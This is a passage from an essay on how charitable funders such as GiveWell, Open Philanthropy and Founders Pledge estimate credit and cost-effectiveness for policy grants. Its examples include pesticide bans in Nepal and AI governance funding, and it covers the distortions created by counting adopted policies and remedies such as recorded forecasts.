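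The credit figure has good support. Dilli Ram Sharma, who chaired the technical committee of the Nepali agency responsible, told GiveWell that pesticide suicide had not been a major focus before the centre arrived, and that nobody knew which products were most common. Sharma might have given a partner too much credit, but not knowing which products to target would have delayed anyone else who wanted these bans.

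The nine-year estimate has much less evidence behind it. GiveWell started with ten years as a reasonable default for policy change in general, then subtracted one because other countries were already moving towards such bans. If the right number is three, the result falls from 44 times to about 15, even if every other input is correct.

Even here, there is some doubt about whether the net effect is positive. GiveWell calculated that in India, a 1% fall in farmers' crop revenue would cancel out the benefit of cutting pesticide suicides by 60%. Studies of earlier bans in Sri Lanka and South Korea found no visible effect on harvests, but they could not rule out a loss as small as 1%. When GiveWell estimated the value of a further grant, it subtracted 30% for possible harm to farming. Evaluators of AI governance grants have no comparable studies to help them decide how much to subtract.

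India also banned several pesticides during the first grant, after the centre advised it. GiveWell thought India would probably have banned them anyway, so it gave the centre little credit. Anyone counting adopted policies would have recorded a success in both countries.

GiveWell then recommended about $7 million more over three years. It estimated that the centre had a 60% chance of affecting policy in Nepal and Sri Lanka, 50% in the Indian state of Maharashtra and 30% in China, where it expected stronger opposition from the pesticide industry. By August 2021, according to GiveWell's *Public Health Regulation Update*, it had recommended about $17 million for four organisations working on such rules.

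Not all of GiveWell's policy grants allow this much detail. When GiveWell funded a programme on alcohol policy, it said it knew "unusually little" about the specific activities for a grant of that size, partly because the programme had not finished choosing its countries. General support for an AI think tank is much more like the alcohol programme than the work in Nepal.

### How Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge estimate policy grants

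Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published its formula for grants in global health and wellbeing in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025): yearly benefit × years of benefit × chance of success, divided by cost. The years of benefit are either how long a benefit lasts or how much sooner it arrives. Hickman mentions that a new policy might change after the next election.

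When staff think something would have happened eventually anyway, they assume by default that a grant brings it forward by five years, about half of GiveWell's figure. On that assumption, the Nepal grant would score about 24 times cash instead of 44. But staff use longer periods for neglected subjects, so they might well have chosen one for Nepal.

If several funders pay for a project, Open Philanthropy takes a share of the credit equal to its share of the cost, or makes a subjective estimate when it doesn't know how much the others spent. Dividing credit by cost prevents two funders from claiming the same benefit, but it doesn't show whether the policy would have passed anyway. A foundation that paid for all of a think tank's work on a bill would claim all of the think tank's credit, even if Congress had already decided to pass the bill.

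Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) shows how much these shares can matter. One of its four examples is a grant to test a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff gave the scanner's development 10% of the credit for the eventual benefit and left 90% for the regulators who would use it and the advocates who would promote it. They assigned 80% of the development credit to Open Philanthropy. They thought anything from 5% to 20% was plausible for development's share, so this one judgment could halve or double the result.

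In another example, a group that campaigns for better treatment of chickens received 80% of the credit for companies' promises in its own country and 10% for their global promises. The staff write that crediting specific groups "involves highly uncertain judgment calls". Companies make these promises almost entirely because of advocacy groups, so the only difficulty is dividing the credit among those groups. Credit for an AI law must also be shared with legislators, officials, companies and events such as the release of ChatGPT.

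Staff compare each result with a minimum, which Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets at around 2,000. This means each dollar should do at least as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return meets the minimum because its expected value is 3,000. If the policy then passes, a careless evaluator might record the full 30,000. But if the policy turned out like the executive order above, 1.4% of that return would be left, or about 430, which is well below the minimum.

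In earlier, very rough internal estimates, Coefficient Giving expected many of its US policy grants to exceed a return of 100 but relatively few to exceed 1,000. It also warns that models can undervalue policy change because the benefits are hard to quantify. That warning is fair before a policy passes, but afterwards evaluators are tempted to overestimate the grant's return.

None of the four sample estimates is about AI, although Open Philanthropy says that similar principles guide all its work. For speculative grants, it relies on hits-based giving and is willing to support work that is more than 90% likely to fail. Its staff ask how much good a project could do in the best plausible case and how much damage in the worst. Its three examples of past hits are the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, the contraceptive pill and the conservative legal movement in the United States.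 It says it chose them for the size of their impact, whether or not that impact was positive.

A funder that expects most grants to fail can easily credit its grants with policies they didn't cause. Suppose 10 of 100 grants cause a policy. If governments adopt the ideas behind one in ten of the other 90 for unrelated reasons, the funder sees 19 apparent successes, nine of them false. The false share grows as the true success rate falls.

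Before he led Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky looked for evidence on how often philanthropists had changed policy. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he reports that the largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to evaluate, and that no study compared a large number of attempts. One example is the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. Its own evaluation estimated that this led to 5.3 to 14.2 million fewer smokers. At 10 million, the cost is $70 per person, which would be a bargain, but Karnofsky had not checked the figures. If nine-tenths of those people would have quit or never started anyway, the cost is $700 per person.

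In *how we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists four uncertainties about any climate grant: whether someone else would have funded the work, whether the work changes policy, whether the policy does what it should at home, and whether that matters globally. It suggests that the combined uncertainty is probably a factor of thousands. Four steps that are each uncertain by a factor of six would be enough, since 6^4 is about 1,300.

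Founders Pledge still tries to estimate credit. The Clean Air Task Force, a grantee, grew quickly after Founders Pledge began recommending it, but interest in climate philanthropy rose at the same time. Founders Pledge researchers Ackva, Buxton-Walsh and Sandkühler therefore constructed four scenarios of how the task force might have grown without the recommendation.

Founders Pledge has published no such figures for its AI grants. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) uses only words to explain five grants worth over $1 million. With this much uncertainty, a single number might suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But without one, readers cannot tell how likely Founders Pledge thought each grant was to succeed, so it will be hard to judge later whether the grants did better or worse than expected.

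### What counting adoptions encourages

Suppose a group can work on one of two bills that would do equal good. With its help, the first bill's chance of passing rises from 90% to 95%, and the second's from 5% to 15%. The group can expect to do twice as much good by working on the second, but a funder that counts adopted bills has a 95% chance of seeing a success if the group chooses the first. A sensible director who needs the grant renewed will choose the first, and will tend to prefer ideas that are already popular.

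Groups can also raise the count by asking for less. If a sponsor drops the strongest clause to win the governor's signature, the bill still counts just as much. Splitting one bill into three might triple the count. Either may be the right decision in a given year, but the count gives the group a reason to make it whether or not it's right.

The count also misses work that keeps a good policy in place. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the UK's work on AI safety, including its AI Security Institute. If this succeeds, the institute continues, but there is no new policy text that could contain the think tank's idea. For the same reason, the count misses the work of the groups that helped persuade the US Senate to drop its proposed ban on state AI laws.

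Groups also find it hard to advertise their influence without losing some of it, because officials who take wording from an outside group seldom want that group to publicise it when fundraising. A funder that rewards only public claims therefore favours groups that are less discreet or had less influence to begin with.

Publicly claiming credit for a policy does more harm in some fields than in others. Berger (2025) writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the grantee Open New York "played an important role" in New York City's largest zoning reform in over 60 years, which the city expects to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Open New York campaigns openly for housing, so this claim probably does it little harm. In AI policy, Senator Cruz used reports of RAND's influence to attack both RAND and Biden's order. A policy that becomes known as one foundation's project is easier for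 the next government to repeal, so a funder that claims credit for a policy can reduce its benefit.

Open Philanthropy tries to protect its decisions from some of this pressure. It worries that staff will avoid good grants that are hard to justify in public, so staff first make the case internally, and other staff write the public explanation later. This seems sensible for choosing grants, but the explanation outsiders see is written after the decision, and they would learn more from what staff expected beforehand.

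### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to write down predictions before making a grant. Open Philanthropy does this, and Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, most of them in seconds or minutes, and had scored 743 as true or false. Events generally happened about as often as staff expected, except that predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. Hickman reports that a later review of about 1,000 predictions found staff slightly optimistic. Events they gave about a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time.

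Knowing how often things happen in general is easier than knowing which grants will succeed. A Brier score measures both by averaging the squared gap between each prediction and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only a little better. They usually scored their own predictions, and 487 were overdue for scoring. This is decent evidence that recording predictions exposes overconfidence, but nobody has shown that it leads to better grants.

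Predictions about policy should also estimate how much the grant changes the chance of adoption. In 2017, two GiveWell staff members put the chance that Nepal would ban at least one of the three pesticides most often used in suicides at 33% and 55%. GiveWell later pointed out that these forecasts covered any ban, whether or not the centre had caused it. A funder should record two probabilities of adoption, one with the grant and one without. Nobody can check the second against the outcome, but writing it down stops an evaluator from lowering it after a success to make the grant look necessary.

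GiveWell publishes forecasts with its grants and has invited outsiders to forecast some of the same questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. AI funders may have to delay publishing their forecasts, because a bill's opponents could quote a supporter who gives it a 10% chance of passing.

Logs of failures are somewhat embarrassing, but they need not ruin a grantee. GiveWell publicly recorded that the changes it had hoped for in India had not happened, and in the same document recommended a grant five times as large as the first. Logs can also record harm that a list of adopted policies leaves out. Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 disappointing and wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes that contributed to the backlash. He thought the original version of California's bill had mobilised at least some influential opponents, which few grantees would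 volunteer about a bill they had sponsored.

Revisiting old estimates is useful even when nothing has failed. More than a year after funding a trial of a cholesterol drug as a treatment for tuberculosis, Open Philanthropy concluded that it should have estimated a chance of success nearer 30% than 40% and a speed-up nearer three years than one. The second change alone triples the estimated benefit. If staff can misjudge a drug trial by this much, funders should expect errors at least as large when they make estimates for a law.

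Interviews with officials take more time, and the interviewer should not be the person who chose the grant. Before mentioning the group or its funder, she should ask what the official was already planning when the group made contact and which other proposals were under discussion. GiveWell's conversation in Nepal shows how much one well-placed person can add. But Nepal's regulator had little reason to hide the centre's help, whereas an American official who admits that a foundation's grantee drafted a rule may have to explain it to Congress. Promising anonymity would help, but others could not check the resulting evidence.

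Portfolio-level review takes the most work. A funder would have to add up everything it spent on a subject, including grants that achieved nothing, and compare the total with everything that spending plausibly caused. Karnofsky thought that answering such questions reasonably well could take an enormous, long-term effort, and he did not expect useful estimates soon.

A smaller version is affordable. Outside evaluators could reconstruct the history of 50 grants at $10,000 each, for a total of $500,000, or about 4% of what Open Philanthropy recommended for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2025. For each grant, $10,000 would pay for a few interviews and a comparison of drafts, which is much less than full process tracing. The funder should choose the 50 at random from all its policy grants, because staff would nominate mostly famous successes.
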